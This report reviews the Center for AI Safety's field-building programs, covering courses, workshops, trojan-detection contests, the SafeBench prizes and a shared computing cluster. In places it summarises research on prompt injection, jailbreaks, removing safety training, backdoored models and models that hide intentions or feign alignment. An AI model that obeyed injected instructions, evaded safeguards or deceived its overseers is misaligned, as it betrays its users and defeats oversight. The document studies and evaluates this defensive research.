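# The Center for AI Safety's academic field-building programs and what they achieved

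## Why CAIS tried to build an academic field, and its courses for students

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) is a San Francisco nonprofit that researches the dangers of artificial intelligence, campaigns for safety standards, and tries to bring more researchers into the subject, an effort it calls field-building. Its director, Dan Hendrycks, was in the last year of a doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, when CAIS opened its first programs in 2022. In an early hiring notice for CAIS, Oliver Z described the aim as a world where most machine learning researchers know the arguments for risks from AI and a significant proportion work directly on safety. The most serious of those risks is existential risk, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe.

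CAIS's name for the research it wanted them to do is ML safety, ML being machine learning. Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, defined it as machine learning research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with the emphasis on long-term risks and on rare, extreme ones. They divided it into four areas:

- Robustness: building systems that withstand attackers and freak events, such as a stop sign that a traffic officer is holding upside down.
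- Monitoring: detecting misuse, unusual inputs and hidden functions, such as a face-recognition gate that someone has secretly trained to open for anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry.
- Alignment: making models represent human values that are hard to specify, and pursue them safely.
- Systemic safety: using machine learning against wider hazards in how people handle AI systems, such as cyberattacks.

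Their argument for a larger safety community is mostly about timing. They cite a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. They add that companies in a race cut corners and that regulators tend to act only after a disaster. Researchers who had already worked out solutions could make safety cheaper for companies and give regulators something concrete to require.

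Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside made the case for working through academia in *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of forum posts from 2022. Much of the older work on AI safety was mathematical and theoretical, and it circulated on forums such as LessWrong and in a few small institutes. Hendrycks and Woodside thought it had made little progress and could not absorb many people, because its practitioners were still unsure which concrete problems to work on. Academic machine learning had an imperfect system of conferences, citations and benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule), and under that system it had progressed from colorizing photographs to superhuman poker and protein folding. Hendrycks and Woodside wanted safety problems defined so that researchers could work on them in the same way, on the condition that they show by measurement that a safety method does not also make systems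 more capable in general. They thought a large community that advanced capabilities in the name of safety would be dangerous.

Newcomers also needed suitable study material. When CAIS released its own course in August 2022, it argued that most existing materials assumed readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk, and it did not want to assume this of machine learning researchers. No existing course on empirical safety research had the lectures, readings and assignments of a university course, so professors had no ready-made course to teach.

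### ML Safety Scholars

The first people to take the new course were undergraduates whom CAIS paid to do it. *Introducing the ML Safety Scholars Program*, the 2022 call for applications, offered nine weeks of remote study from June 20 to August 19, at 30 to 40 hours a week, with a $4,500 stipend on completion. Applicants needed calculus, some programming, and either linear algebra or statistics, but no background in machine learning.

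The first two weeks used an open MIT course to teach the basics of perceptrons, regression and gradient descent. Weeks three to five covered deep learning, from image classifiers through backpropagation to attention and reinforcement learning, with material from the University of Michigan, New York University and the company Hugging Face. Each week covered about three weeks of ordinary university lectures. Weeks six to eight used Hendrycks's own material, starting with accident models and robustness, then moving to monitoring and alignment, and ending with systemic safety and a discussion of existential risk. Week nine was for a final project, which students could skip at a cost of $500.

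All of this material was public or soon would be, so anyone could have studied it alone for free. CAIS added money, deadlines and other people to learn with. Teaching assistants held 16 office hours a week across time zones, students had to attend a weekly discussion section, and outside speakers such as Holden Karnofsky and Victoria Krakovna took questions.

Thomas Woodside, who managed the program, published a retrospective in November 2022. Over 450 people had applied, and CAIS had admitted just over 100. Of these, 63 graduated, from 14 countries, about half of them in the United States. Another 41 dropped out, some for more than one reason. Thirteen gave personal, family or health reasons, and twelve wanted to spend the time on something else. Eight had found the work harder or longer than they expected, and eight had plagiarized. Four never handed in the first assignment or answered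 a message. Every applicant had ticked a box confirming that they had 30 to 40 hours free each week, but many told Woodside they had thought the figure was exaggerated.

Plagiarism was more common than the dropout list suggests. Woodside suspected 19 students, close to a fifth of the intake, but plagiarism was a factor in only eight departures, so most of the suspected students seem to have stayed on. He admitted that he had naively assumed people involved in effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most good by careful calculation, would not cheat. At least two students appeared to have enrolled only to collect the stipend by copying, and CAIS expelled them. He blamed much of the remaining plagiarism on his own rules. He had written no clear policy at the start and had been reluctant to grant extensions, and struggling students copied more.

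Women dropped out far more often than men. Woodside's regression gave an odds ratio of 5.5, with an 80 percent confidence interval from 2.6 to 12. The customary 95 percent interval would be wider, roughly 1.7 to 18, so the gap is probably real but its size is very uncertain. Women cited personal, family or health reasons more often (20 percent against 9 percent of men), and Woodside detected plagiarism among them more often (17 percent against 5). He thought he should have followed up sooner with students who fell behind, especially women. Men made up 78 percent of graduates.

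The program covered deep learning too quickly, and students fell behind. Woodside estimated that the safety section shrank from three weeks to about two, even though the program had been extended to ten weeks. He recommended dropping introductory machine learning to leave more time for the other material. The discussion sections also went badly because there were too few assistants to lead small groups and some students kept their cameras and microphones off in breakout rooms.

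The graduates were nonetheless pleased. In an anonymous survey, 44 of the 63 said the program had made them think AI safety a more important problem, and one said less important. Nearly half reported working more than 30 hours a week. Most would not have taken part without the stipend, but only five named money as their main motive. Every graduate answered, because CAIS withheld the final payment until they declared that they had. This prevented selective replies among graduates, but the survey still missed the 41 people who had already left. The 44 are a little over 40 percent of everyone who started, which is a minimum, since some dropouts may also have come to see AI safety as more important. Woodside himself pointed out the bias. He also said he would now include more of the counterarguments to AI risk, a fair concern given that the survey asked students whether the course had persuaded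 them.

Ninety percent of the graduates had already had some contact with effective altruism or AI safety, 66 percent had read a book on AI safety, and 29 percent had finished the conceptual reading program AGI Safety Fundamentals or something similar. CAIS had advertised on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong and through effective altruism's online courses and local groups, which helps explain these figures. "Some contact" can mean very little, and most of these students had never done a structured reading program, so they still had plenty to learn. About half were in their first or second year of university, early enough for a summer to change what they went on to study. But the program mainly gave technical training to people who had already heard the argument for AI safety. It hardly tested whether CAIS could persuade machine learning students who hadn't heard it, the group Hendrycks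 had designed the course for.

What the graduates did afterwards would be better evidence of the program's success than any exit survey. Woodside called a later survey the real test of the program and planned one for spring 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing the organization's year, does not mention the Scholars or any results from that survey, although CAIS did model the program's cost-effectiveness that July. There was also no second class to compare with the first. A reader who asked about 2023 under the original call for applications was told that CAIS would not run the program again that year, but was not told why.

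### The money from FTX

One possible reason is money. The stipends came from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX, through a scheme that gave outside "regrantors" budgets to hand out. In its first public update, the FTX Future Fund (2022) listed up to $490,000 for ML Safety Scholars, enough for 100 students. The 63 graduates' stipends cannot have totaled more than $283,500. The fund also listed two other CAIS projects, with $50,000 for a competition on detecting hidden functions in neural networks and $30,000 for prizes at a computer vision conference.

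The three listed grants total less than a tenth of what FTX's lawyers later said FTX had paid CAIS, though the fund's update covered only the period to mid-June. In a bankruptcy filing of October 25, 2023, the lawyers put the payments between May and September 2022 at $6.5 million, according to crypto.news in *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. FTX's new management wanted CAIS to hand over documents about the payments, PYMNTS reported in *FTX Seeks Answers on Sam Bankman-Fried's Payment to AI Nonprofit*. The lawyers asked the court for permission to issue subpoenas, complaining that CAIS had not given an account voluntarily.

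FTX collapsed in November 2022, within days of Woodside's retrospective. The Future Fund's advisers resigned and said they expected most of its current grants to go unpaid, as Kahn (2022) reported in *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research*. Kahn also feared that disillusionment with effective altruism would keep talented students out of AI safety. The Scholars were unaffected because they had finished in August, but a contest for benchmark ideas backed by the same regranting scheme was cancelled. Someone replying under the Center for AI Safety's *Prizes for ML Safety Benchmark Ideas* confirmed the cancellation and guessed that the funding had gone.

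CAIS soon found other funding. In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, recommended $5,160,000 in general support (*Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)*). It followed with $4,025,729 in April 2023. A grant of $1,433,000 came between those two awards, and Good Ventures (2023) lists it as *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes*. That grant also paid for a workshop on adversarial robustness and for competition prizes at the NeurIPS conference of 2022. The overlap with FTX's list suggests that Open Philanthropy took over some of what FTX had promised to fund. Because CAIS received over $5 million in unrestricted support in November 2022, the loss of FTX at best partly explains why ML Safety Scholars ended. The program took more than 30 hours of its manager's week and two in five students dropped out, so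 it may have looked like too much work to repeat. Open Philanthropy then wound down its support with *Center for AI Safety — Exit Grant (October 2023)*, an award of $1,866,559 that it expected to cover about a year of operations.

### Intro to ML Safety

CAIS kept the part of the summer program that it had written itself and turned it into a shorter course, Intro to ML Safety. It reused Hendrycks's lectures and assignments but dropped the general machine learning, and students now had to know deep learning before they started. The course took about five hours a week for eight weeks, or roughly 40 hours, compared with about 300 for the summer program. CAIS first ran it from September to November 2022, with one track for people new to AI safety and another for those who already knew the arguments about existential risk. Students who completed the course received $1,000 if they were eligible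 to work in the United States. CAIS cut the stipend to $500 for the run that began in February 2023.

A typical week included an hour of recorded lectures, an hour or two each of reading and written work, and an hour of discussion with a teaching assistant. The syllabus began with hazard analysis, the methods engineers use to study accidents, and then covered the four areas of ML safety in turn. Students learned, for example, how to generate inputs that fool a classifier and how to train a model to resist them. The course ended with existential risk. About 100 students, researchers and industry engineers joined two online cohorts in 2023, by CAIS's count. They were a broader mix than the undergraduates of 2022, but CAIS's review of the year does not give the number who finished or who had been interested beforehand.

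The most detailed outside assessment is *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, which an oil and gas engineer wrote in 2022 after watching the lectures within weeks of their release. The reviewer acknowledged having no background in machine learning but had worked with industrial safety, and liked the course's engineering approach, especially the idea of stacking several imperfect barriers. However, many of the robustness examples concerned image classifiers, and the reviewer could not see how rotating pictures would help to align a far more powerful system. The reviewer was most disappointed by the section on existential risk, which offered opinions from famous people and what the reviewer called surface-level arguments, but no concrete account of how present systems might lead to catastrophe.

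Woodside, who had helped make the course, replied within the review. He agreed that the image techniques would not carry over directly but thought they gave insight into what general robustness requires. He answered the charge that robustness work just makes classifiers better by saying that robust models tend to be less accurate. He also said the existential risk section was unfinished and would be complete by the end of the fall. A commenter then defended the section's light treatment as deliberate. The commenter said the course was for both people already worried about existential risk and people who cared only about the technical content, and that pressing the argument on the second group might put them off or stop them recommending the course. The reviewer disagreed and thought it would be better to cut the section than to quote celebrities without engaging with the arguments.

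Both had a point, and their disagreement stems from the plan to build an academic field. CAIS needed professors who doubted existential risk but could teach adversarial robustness in good faith. But a student who learns the techniques without the reasons for them may go on to ordinary robustness research, which machine learning departments were already doing. The early 2023 syllabus lists the same six dangers that the reviewer had found thinly argued, including weaponized AI and systems that hide their intentions until they are strong enough to act on them, but it isn't detailed enough to tell whether the arguments had improved.

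Few professors, if any, seem to have adopted the course. CAIS planned to run versions at some universities in the fall of 2022 and let students meet in person wherever someone would lead a local section, but these were still CAIS's own sections. Its annual reviews for 2023 and 2024 don't name any university that offered the course itself, and given its aim, CAIS would have had strong reason to mention one.

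### The textbook and a wider audience

By the end of 2023, CAIS was preparing to teach a different audience. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024) covers technical problems such as opaque models and adversarial attacks, along with safety engineering, collective action problems and AI governance. Taylor & Francis published the book in December 2024, and it is free to read online. CAIS's *CAIS Field Building* page describes the book and its course as a non-technical introduction, and lists Intro to ML Safety further down, among its student resources. The book's online edition includes praise from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and Boaz Barak. Barak recommended it even to readers who disagree with some of its arguments.

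The online course based on the book had 240 participants in 2024, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), more than twice as many as the two 2023 cohorts of Intro to ML Safety combined. CAIS also began to recruit students well outside its old circle. *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025), a notice sent to a mailing list of European political scientists, advertised a cohort that ran from November 2025 to February 2026. The course still took about five hours a week, now over 13 weeks, and the notice offered a certificate but mentioned no stipend. People who sign up on those terms are unlikely to be motivated by money, whereas some of the 2022 scholars may have been.

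In late 2026 the Center for AI Safety was advertising the course on its homepage with the line "Training 1000+ future AI safety leaders." It is unclear what makes a participant a future leader, or whether the figure counts everyone who enrolled or only those who finished. If it counts enrollments, the total has at least quadrupled since 2024. CAIS now also offers a free Coursera course that condenses the book into three modules on what drives AI progress, the main risks, and governance. The homepage gives no enrollment figure for that course.

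## Conference workshops, competitions and prizes

A course takes years to produce a researcher, whereas CAIS aimed its workshops and prizes at people who already had careers in machine learning, hoping to make its chosen problems worth their time. Most machine learning research appears at a handful of large conferences, which let independent groups run one-day workshops on particular subfields. Each workshop has its own call for papers and an easier review than the main conference. Researchers whose papers are accepted can list them on a CV, present them, and meet others working on the same problem.

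CAIS also offered cash prizes. A commenter on the Center for AI Safety's announcement of one contest in 2022 liked that the prizes were large enough to attract serious work from outside the effective altruism community. The commenter said earlier prizes had drawn little outside work, but had also been small.

### The 2022 workshop and its prizes for risk analysis

CAIS ran its ML Safety Workshop in December 2022 at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. It invited papers on all four areas of ML safety and offered $100,000 in prizes. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, half the money was for the best papers and half was for papers that discussed how their work could help reduce catastrophic or existential risks from AI.

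CAIS believed this was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to emphasize existential risk and discuss it explicitly. That may be right, but *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report* (Krakovna, 2019) describes a similar, earlier workshop at ICLR, another leading conference. Krakovna co-organized it partly to bring together researchers on near-term and long-term safety. Its subjects included reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. The payment for writing about existential risk does seem to have been new.

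The workshop papers varied in topic and in how closely they related to safety. *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) won a best-paper award for showing that simple handwritten inputs could make the language model GPT-3 abandon its instructions. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety*, a newsletter issue from the day of the workshop, highlighted others. One team traced the circuit a language model uses for a small grammatical task, another found that debate did not help people answer questions better, and a third got around an image generator's safety filter. One paper offered a more accurate formula for scaling laws, which predict how models improve as they grow. That is hard to see as mainly safety research, since better scaling laws help anyone who trains large models.

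To win money for an x-risk analysis, authors had to explain how their work related to existential risk from AI and engage with existing arguments for the risk or strategies to reduce it. The announcement did not require a particular format, but CAIS's director had recently helped to write one. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, borrowed a formula from risk analysis:

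Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

The multiplication signs only mean that the three factors interact. A chemical plant can reduce the risk from a leak by using safer chemicals (hazard), building far from towns (exposure) or giving its workers protective clothing (vulnerability). In AI, alignment research reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure, and robustness makes systems less vulnerable. Systemic safety can affect all three.

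Hendrycks and Mazeika's X-Risk Sheet has 15 questions. Eight concern the work's long-term effect on advanced AI. Authors explain how their work should reduce existential risk and list the dangers it affects directly and the factors it affects indirectly, such as an organization's safety culture or the cost of adding a safety feature. They also describe a future scenario in which the research could prevent a sudden, large-scale loss of life, and tick boxes for weaknesses, such as reliance on strong theoretical assumptions. Six questions cover how the work affects general capabilities, including how it might bring existential risks closer. The last is for doubts and clarifications.

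Hendrycks and Mazeika filled in sheets for several existing papers. One paper was on adversarial training, which trains an image classifier on deliberately corrupted images so that it can withstand them later. They argued that a powerful AI pursuing an imperfect goal would act like an attacker and exploit every flaw in the goal, so goals will also need to withstand attack. They conceded that the paper's measure of corruption might not carry over from images to goals. They also ticked the box for competitive pressure, because adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary images and costs more. Another sheet covered Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games they had built with colleagues to test whether AI agents behave morally. They admitted on that sheet that the project had sped up a popular software library, which contributed slightly to general capabilities.

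Few machine learning papers discuss how they might do harm in this way, and answering honestly takes some thought. But authors can also easily add a risk analysis to finished research, and the adversarial training paper needed no changes to fit the sheet. Hendrycks and Mazeika accept indirect benefits on principle, because accidents in complex systems rarely have a single root cause. One of the benefits they list for adversarial training is "field-building through creating a metric." Counting indirect benefits is sound safety engineering, but it also means that almost any competent robustness paper could qualify.

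It is doubtful that paying for an appendix changes what people study next. A proper test would compare entrants' publications before and after the workshop with those of similar researchers who never entered. CAIS recommended that kind of comparison in 2023, but its own cost-effectiveness model relied on estimates from practitioners, who thought later research shifted only very slightly. There is also little sign that the practice spread. The ML Safety Newsletter's *An Example of an Emergent Internal Optimizer* mentions a paper at the main NeurIPS conference, on the emotions that videos provoke, whose appendix analyzes advanced AI risks. Mazeika and Hendrycks co-wrote that paper.

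### A second workshop, and the socials

CAIS returned to NeurIPS in December 2024 with a workshop on the safety of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The workshop accepted 34 of 51 submissions (Center for AI Safety, 2024). This high acceptance rate suits field-building because newcomers can get in easily, but it also makes acceptance weak evidence of a paper's quality. CAIS's annual reviews give no matching figures for 2022, so it is hard to tell whether interest had grown.

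The socials took even less effort, since people only had to turn up. In *ML Safety NeurIPS Social*, Krueger, Lummis and Clymer (2022) invited anyone interested in AI safety or already working on it to a loosely structured evening with suggested topics such as threat models and governance. Attendees could use the conference app to arrange one-on-one meetings. In 2023 CAIS helped organize socials at NeurIPS and at ICML, another large conference. The Center for AI Safety (2023) reported that roughly 300 researchers came to each. The following year it held socials at ICML and ICLR and estimated a combined attendance of just over 200. Part of the drop may come from replacing NeurIPS with ICLR.

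These evenings were cheap, at around $5,000 in CAIS's cost model, and a conversation can start a collaboration. But attendance is a very loose measure of what they achieved. For the 2022 social, CAIS's modelers roughly estimated how many people had stayed for more than five minutes. People who already worked on safety were also invited, and the headcounts do not separate them from people who were just curious about it.

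### Competitions on hidden functions

Unlike workshops, competitions give researchers a specific problem to work on. CAIS's main competition was about trojans, which are hidden functions in a neural network that have no effect until a trigger appears. In the Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS 2022, entrants competed for $50,000 by trying to tell whether a network contained a trojan designed to be hard to find.

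CAIS cared about trojans because an advanced AI might also hide its intentions. Hendrycks and Mazeika called trojans a microcosm of that problem. They acknowledged that the work might be irrelevant if planted trojans differ too much from what a future system might hide, but thought the methods had some chance of transferring.

CAIS helped host a second competition in 2023, which added a track on red-teaming large language models (attacking them to find weaknesses). CAIS counted more than 125 teams and over 3,400 submissions. That is about 27 per team, so most submissions were probably repeated attempts to improve a score. Even so, many people worked on a problem that CAIS had helped choose. It is unknown how many of them continued after the competition.

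The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) also tried to redirect research on adversarial robustness, which was already an active field. Much of that research dealt with changes to an image that are too small for people to see. At the ECCV computer vision conference in 2022, CAIS offered three best-paper awards for work on other threats, including attacks that people can see and attacks that a model's designers had not foreseen. This was a modest request, because researchers could keep their methods and only had to study different kinds of attack.

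### From benchmark ideas to SafeBench

In the fall of 2022, the issue of the ML Safety Newsletter that advertised the workshop also listed $625,000 in prizes for models that forecast world events and $100,000 for models that recognize moral ambiguity. Details of a $500,000 benchmarking competition were to follow in the next issue.

CAIS cancelled a contest for benchmark ideas that had offered $50,000 to $100,000 for each winning idea, and at least $100,000 in total. Entrants could submit a short write-up without a dataset or code. CAIS had planned to accept entries until August 2023, with Hendrycks, Paul Christiano and Collin Burns as judges. *Robustness and Evolution*, a newsletter issue from January 2023, still described the contest as under way and called it SafeBench. Oliver Z of CAIS later wrote that a competition had lost its funding "due to the FTX Collapse," almost certainly referring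 to this one.

CAIS revived the name on March 25, 2024, with $250,000 from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder of research. The argument for benchmarks was still that researchers compete on whatever the field measures, so a good measure of safety should draw work toward safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika had argued that benchmarks make research goals concrete and tractable and can prompt large community efforts.

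The new contest required either a finished paper or a thorough write-up with source code, rather than just an idea, according to the Center for AI Safety's *$250K in Prizes*. Code and data had to be public by default, although CAIS would make case-by-case decisions about dangerous capabilities. The four categories were robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications, the last of which covered the wider hazards that CAIS had previously called systemic safety. *Challenges or prizes related to top problems*, an online list of contests, gives six judging criteria: whether a benchmark clearly assessed safety, whether progress on it would be beneficial, how fine-grained it was, how easily researchers could evaluate results, whether its difficulty was appropriate, and whether it came with code.

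By the February 2025 deadline, CAIS had received nearly 100 submissions. Hendrycks judged them with the machine learning professors Zico Kolter and Bo Li and with Mark Greaves of the research program AI2050. In April, CAIS announced eight winners.

| Benchmark | Prize | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | $50,000 | Hacking skill, on 40 professional-level tasks |
| AgentDojo | $50,000 | Whether agents can do their job while under attack, on 97 tasks with 629 security tests |
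| BackdoorLLM | $50,000 | How easily attackers can plant hidden functions in language models |
| CVE-Bench | $20,000 | Whether agents can exploit 40 critical flaws in real web applications |
| JailBreakV | $20,000 | Whether tricks that defeat text models also work on models that accept images |
| Poser | $20,000 | Whether a model's internals reveal that it is only pretending to be aligned, using 324 pairs of models |
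| Situational Awareness Dataset | $20,000 | What models know about themselves and their circumstances, with over 13,000 questions |
| BioLP-bench | $20,000 | Whether models can find and correct mistakes in biology lab protocols |

Robustness was the most popular category, as one would expect from academics already working on it. CAIS praised Poser and the Situational Awareness Dataset as less conventional entries and hoped for more like them.

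When Cybench won, the US and UK governments' AI safety institutes and Anthropic had already used it to evaluate leading models, according to *An Open Letter Attempts to Block OpenAI Restructuring*, the Center for AI Safety newsletter issue that announced the winners. Its tasks come from "capture the flag" contests, in which hackers break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Yan explained in *Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* that the benchmark draws on four such contests and rates each task by how long the first human team took to solve it, from two minutes to about 25 hours. Its makers also split the tasks into smaller steps so that evaluators can see where a model gets stuck. By late 2026, however, its 40 tasks, which human teams had solved in about a day or less, are probably too easy to separate the best models.

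AgentDojo addresses the problem that Perez and Ribeiro won their 2022 award for studying. An AI agent reads emails, files and web pages, any of which may contain instructions planted by an attacker. AgentDojo measures how often the agent completes the user's task and how often the attack succeeds. Researchers can add new tasks, attacks and defenses, so it should go out of date more slowly than a fixed set of tests.

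### Did SafeBench cause the work it rewarded?

The Center for AI Safety's benchmark competition probably did not prompt the work behind at least two of its three first-prize winners. AgentDojo had appeared at NeurIPS 2024, months before the award, according to Invariant Labs' *Invariant Research wins first prize of Center for AI Safety competition* (2025). BackdoorLLM was posted in August 2024, five months after the contest opened, and went on to NeurIPS in 2025. Because a benchmark can take many months to build, work on it may have begun before the contest. Both were the kind of work that academics publish anyway, and the rules allowed any benchmark released after the opening day, regardless of when work on it had started.

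The prize money was also probably a weak incentive for large teams. Cybench has 27 authors, including the well-known Stanford computer scientists Dan Boneh and Percy Liang, and an equal split of its prize would come to less than $1,900 each. But BioLP-bench has a single author, and $20,000 is a strong incentive for one person. The contest was open for 11 months, long enough to start a project from nothing, and some of the entries that did not win may exist only because of it. CAIS has not said how many entrants began their work after hearing of the prize.

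A prize can still help work that already exists by bringing it attention and showing university departments that the subject matters. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor and one of Cybench's authors, took the award as a sign that "rigorous, policy-relevant research has a vital role to play," as quoted in Stanford Law School's *Tool Co-Created by Stanford Law Student Wins AI Safety Prize*. SafeBench also reached senior academics, whom CAIS's student courses were unlikely to attract. But not all the winners were new to CAIS. Joshua Clymer, Poser's first author, had helped run the 2022 social.

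### Benchmarks that mostly measure capability

While SafeBench was open, CAIS published the 2024 paper *Safetywashing*, which found that scores on most language model benchmarks, including many safety benchmarks, closely track general capability and the computing power used in training. CAIS concluded that much "safety" work was therefore not measuring or improving anything distinct from capability.

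Hendrycks and Mazeika had illustrated the problem in 2022 with image classifiers. More accurate classifiers tended to be better at spotting unusual images, so a researcher could raise the safety score just by building a more accurate model that would have been built anyway. Hendrycks had long wanted researchers to take measurements to rule this out, and SafeBench's rules required benchmarks to "clearly delineate safety and capabilities."

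Half of the winners don't fit that rule well. Cybench, CVE-Bench and BioLP-bench all measure skills that could be dangerous, and the Situational Awareness Dataset measures an ability that might help a model deceive its testers. Scores on such tests should rise as models improve. They are useful to a government or company deciding how carefully to handle a new model, and the judges had good reason to value that. But CAIS argued for benchmarks on the grounds that researchers would compete to improve their scores, and raising a model's score on Cybench means making it better at hacking.

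AgentDojo and JailBreakV are closer to what CAIS wanted, because a better result means that a model resists attack. AgentDojo also scores usefulness separately from security, which exposes a defense that works only by making the agent useless. There is some evidence that resistance to attack is distinct from capability. In March 2026 a group that included CAIS-affiliated researchers reported on a red-teaming competition in which the two were only weakly correlated. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the more capable and the more vulnerable models. The group planned to hold further competitions and update its results every quarter, because fixed benchmarks soon become too easy or go out of date.

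## The computing cluster and the philosophy fellowship

By 2023, many university researchers could not study the language models they wanted to because the models were too large for their equipment, so a prize would not have helped them. CAIS offered them free use of a computing cluster. Philosophers need little equipment, so CAIS instead paid them to work full-time on AI safety for seven months.

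### Why universities lacked chips

Language models run on graphics processors, or GPUs, which each have a fixed amount of memory. The largest version of Llama 2, which Meta released for download in 2023, has 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At the usual two bytes each, they take up 140 gigabytes. The A100, the Nvidia chip in CAIS's cluster, has 80 gigabytes, so a researcher needs two just to load the model. Retraining the whole model takes several times more memory, because the computer must also keep track of how to change each parameter. Researchers can use shortcuts that adjust only a small part of a model, but a publishable experiment usually takes many runs.

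Steven Basart, who led research and development at CAIS, said that safety work "has recently become very cost prohibitive." The quote comes from *Accelerating AI Safety Research at Lower Cost in the Cloud* (2024), a case study by WEKA, which sold CAIS its storage software. Campuses were also short of space and electricity for new clusters, and few researchers had the skills to build and run one. Basart thought it was better for researchers to share one cluster than for each of them to spend millions.

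CAIS opened its cluster in February 2023 on machines in Oracle's cloud, with a team to support the users. Scheduling software divided the chips among projects. One project might run many small simulations, each on its own chip, while another might need a group of chips for a single language model. Anyone working on ML safety could apply, but capacity was limited, and *Applications for CAIS Compute Cluster* describes the application as "primarily for professors." Giving professors priority was a reasonable way to ration chips, since their students would use the cluster too, but it favored people who already had a post and a research group.

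Researchers sharing the cluster kept separate copies of the same training data, and one unexpectedly generated 50 terabytes of synthetic data. The storage system could not look up files fast enough, which slowed everyone down, while 70 percent of the fast drives inside the computing machines sat unused. CAIS moved its data onto those drives and set quotas. According to WEKA, which had a product to sell, storage costs fell by 90 percent and the number of researchers using the cluster at any one time rose from about 30 to over 200. The savings are plausible, but a growing program would have added users anyway.

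### 256 chips or 80

CAIS's application form lists 256 A100s for the cluster, while the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Compute Cluster* lists 80. The larger figure is probably older. The form's text still invites people to apply, below a notice that applications are closed, so CAIS probably wrote that text early on.

The web page with the smaller figure was still online in November 2026, but much of it must be older, because it lists just over 2,500 citations for the cluster and CAIS had already reported more than 4,000 by the end of 2024. The cluster had therefore probably dropped to 80 chips by some point in 2024. WEKA's April 2024 study mentions an initial cluster of ten machines, which would be 80 chips, since Oracle's A100 machines hold eight each. However, "initial" could also mean that WEKA started with part of a larger cluster.

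Eighty A100 chips shared among 150 active researchers is about one chip for every two people. That is enough to test, probe or partly retrain a model that someone else has built, but far too little to train a leading model. The A100 is also an older chip, which Nvidia released in 2020.

### Users, papers and a survey

| Date of the figures | Researchers | Papers | Citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | about 200 | 32 | not reported |
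| End of 2024 | about 350 | 109 | over 4,000 |
| Cluster page, online in November 2026 but apparently written in 2024 | over 150 active | about 100 | over 2,500 |

In November 2023, the cluster's 200 users were working on 63 projects. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) counted 77 new papers in 2024, more than twice the total for the cluster's first ten months. Some of that increase came from work begun in 2023, which would often be published the following year. CAIS does not seem to have published a later total.

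The papers average about 37 citations each, but citations are usually spread very unevenly, so a few famous papers probably account for a large share. It is also unclear how much computing a project had to use before CAIS counted its paper.

CAIS asked the cluster's users what difference it made. It reported that 70 percent of the labs that replied said their project would not have been possible at its current scope without the cluster, and the other 30 percent said it sped up their research significantly. CAIS did not say how many labs it asked or how many replied, so the percentages could come from as few as ten labs. The labs were also judging a free service that they presumably wanted to keep.

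Even if the answers were candid, "in its current scope" doesn't rule out a smaller version of the same project on a smaller model. The survey results also don't show what the labs would have studied otherwise. If CAIS allowed a security professor to test attacks on large models instead of small ones, it improved the research but didn't bring a new researcher into the field.

### Who wrote the papers

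CAIS's web page lists 56 papers, about half of the eventual 109. Hendrycks wrote or co-wrote eight of them. CAIS presents another two as its own research in its annual reviews, so it produced at least ten of the 56. Other staff may have written a few more, but roughly four-fifths of the listed papers seem to come from outside the organization.

The Center for AI Safety also names 16 professors as collaborators, from universities including Berkeley, Stanford, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. They appear on 25 of the 46 outside papers. David Wagner of Berkeley, David Bau of Northeastern and Cihang Xie of UC Santa Cruz account for 15 of those 25, five each. Four of the 16 professors have no papers on the list, though the list is incomplete. The other 21 papers come from other university groups and from people already known for safety research, such as Owain Evans, who is an author of four.

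Most of the papers fit at least one of CAIS's four areas of ML safety. At least seven are about trojans, the subject of CAIS's main competitions. Several of the others have clear findings:

- Andy Zou and colleagues showed that a program could automatically get around the safeguards on GPT-4 and other leading models. CAIS counts this paper as its own.
- Pranav Gade and colleagues found that a few hundred dollars was enough to strip the safety training from a version of Llama 2, after which it refused fewer than 1 percent of harmful instructions. The result came up in the US Senate's AI forums.
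- Lorenzo Pacchiardi and colleagues could tell with high accuracy whether a model had just lied by asking it a fixed set of unrelated questions.
- Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that a model trained on the statement "A is B" does not automatically learn that B is A.

Policymakers and government testers directly used some of this work. The US and UK AI safety institutes relied on HarmBench, a CAIS benchmark on the list, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

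Judging by their titles and subjects, about seven of the 56 papers look like ordinary machine learning rather than safety research. One improves an image-recognition model, another improves the numerical summaries that language models make of text, and two test how well AI agents carry out tasks on websites. In *Safetywashing*, CAIS criticized this kind of overlap with capabilities research, yet it gave these projects free use of its cluster. Two papers on detecting malware and software flaws count as systemic safety, though they have little to do with human extinction.

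### From open applications to grantees

CAIS later stopped taking outside applications. The known way for new academics to get access was then through Schmidt Sciences, which funded SafeBench. In February 2025, Schmidt Sciences chose 27 projects for a $10 million program on the science of AI safety. The program offered computing from CAIS and access to OpenAI's models. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) gave much the same reason as CAIS had two years earlier, that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute.

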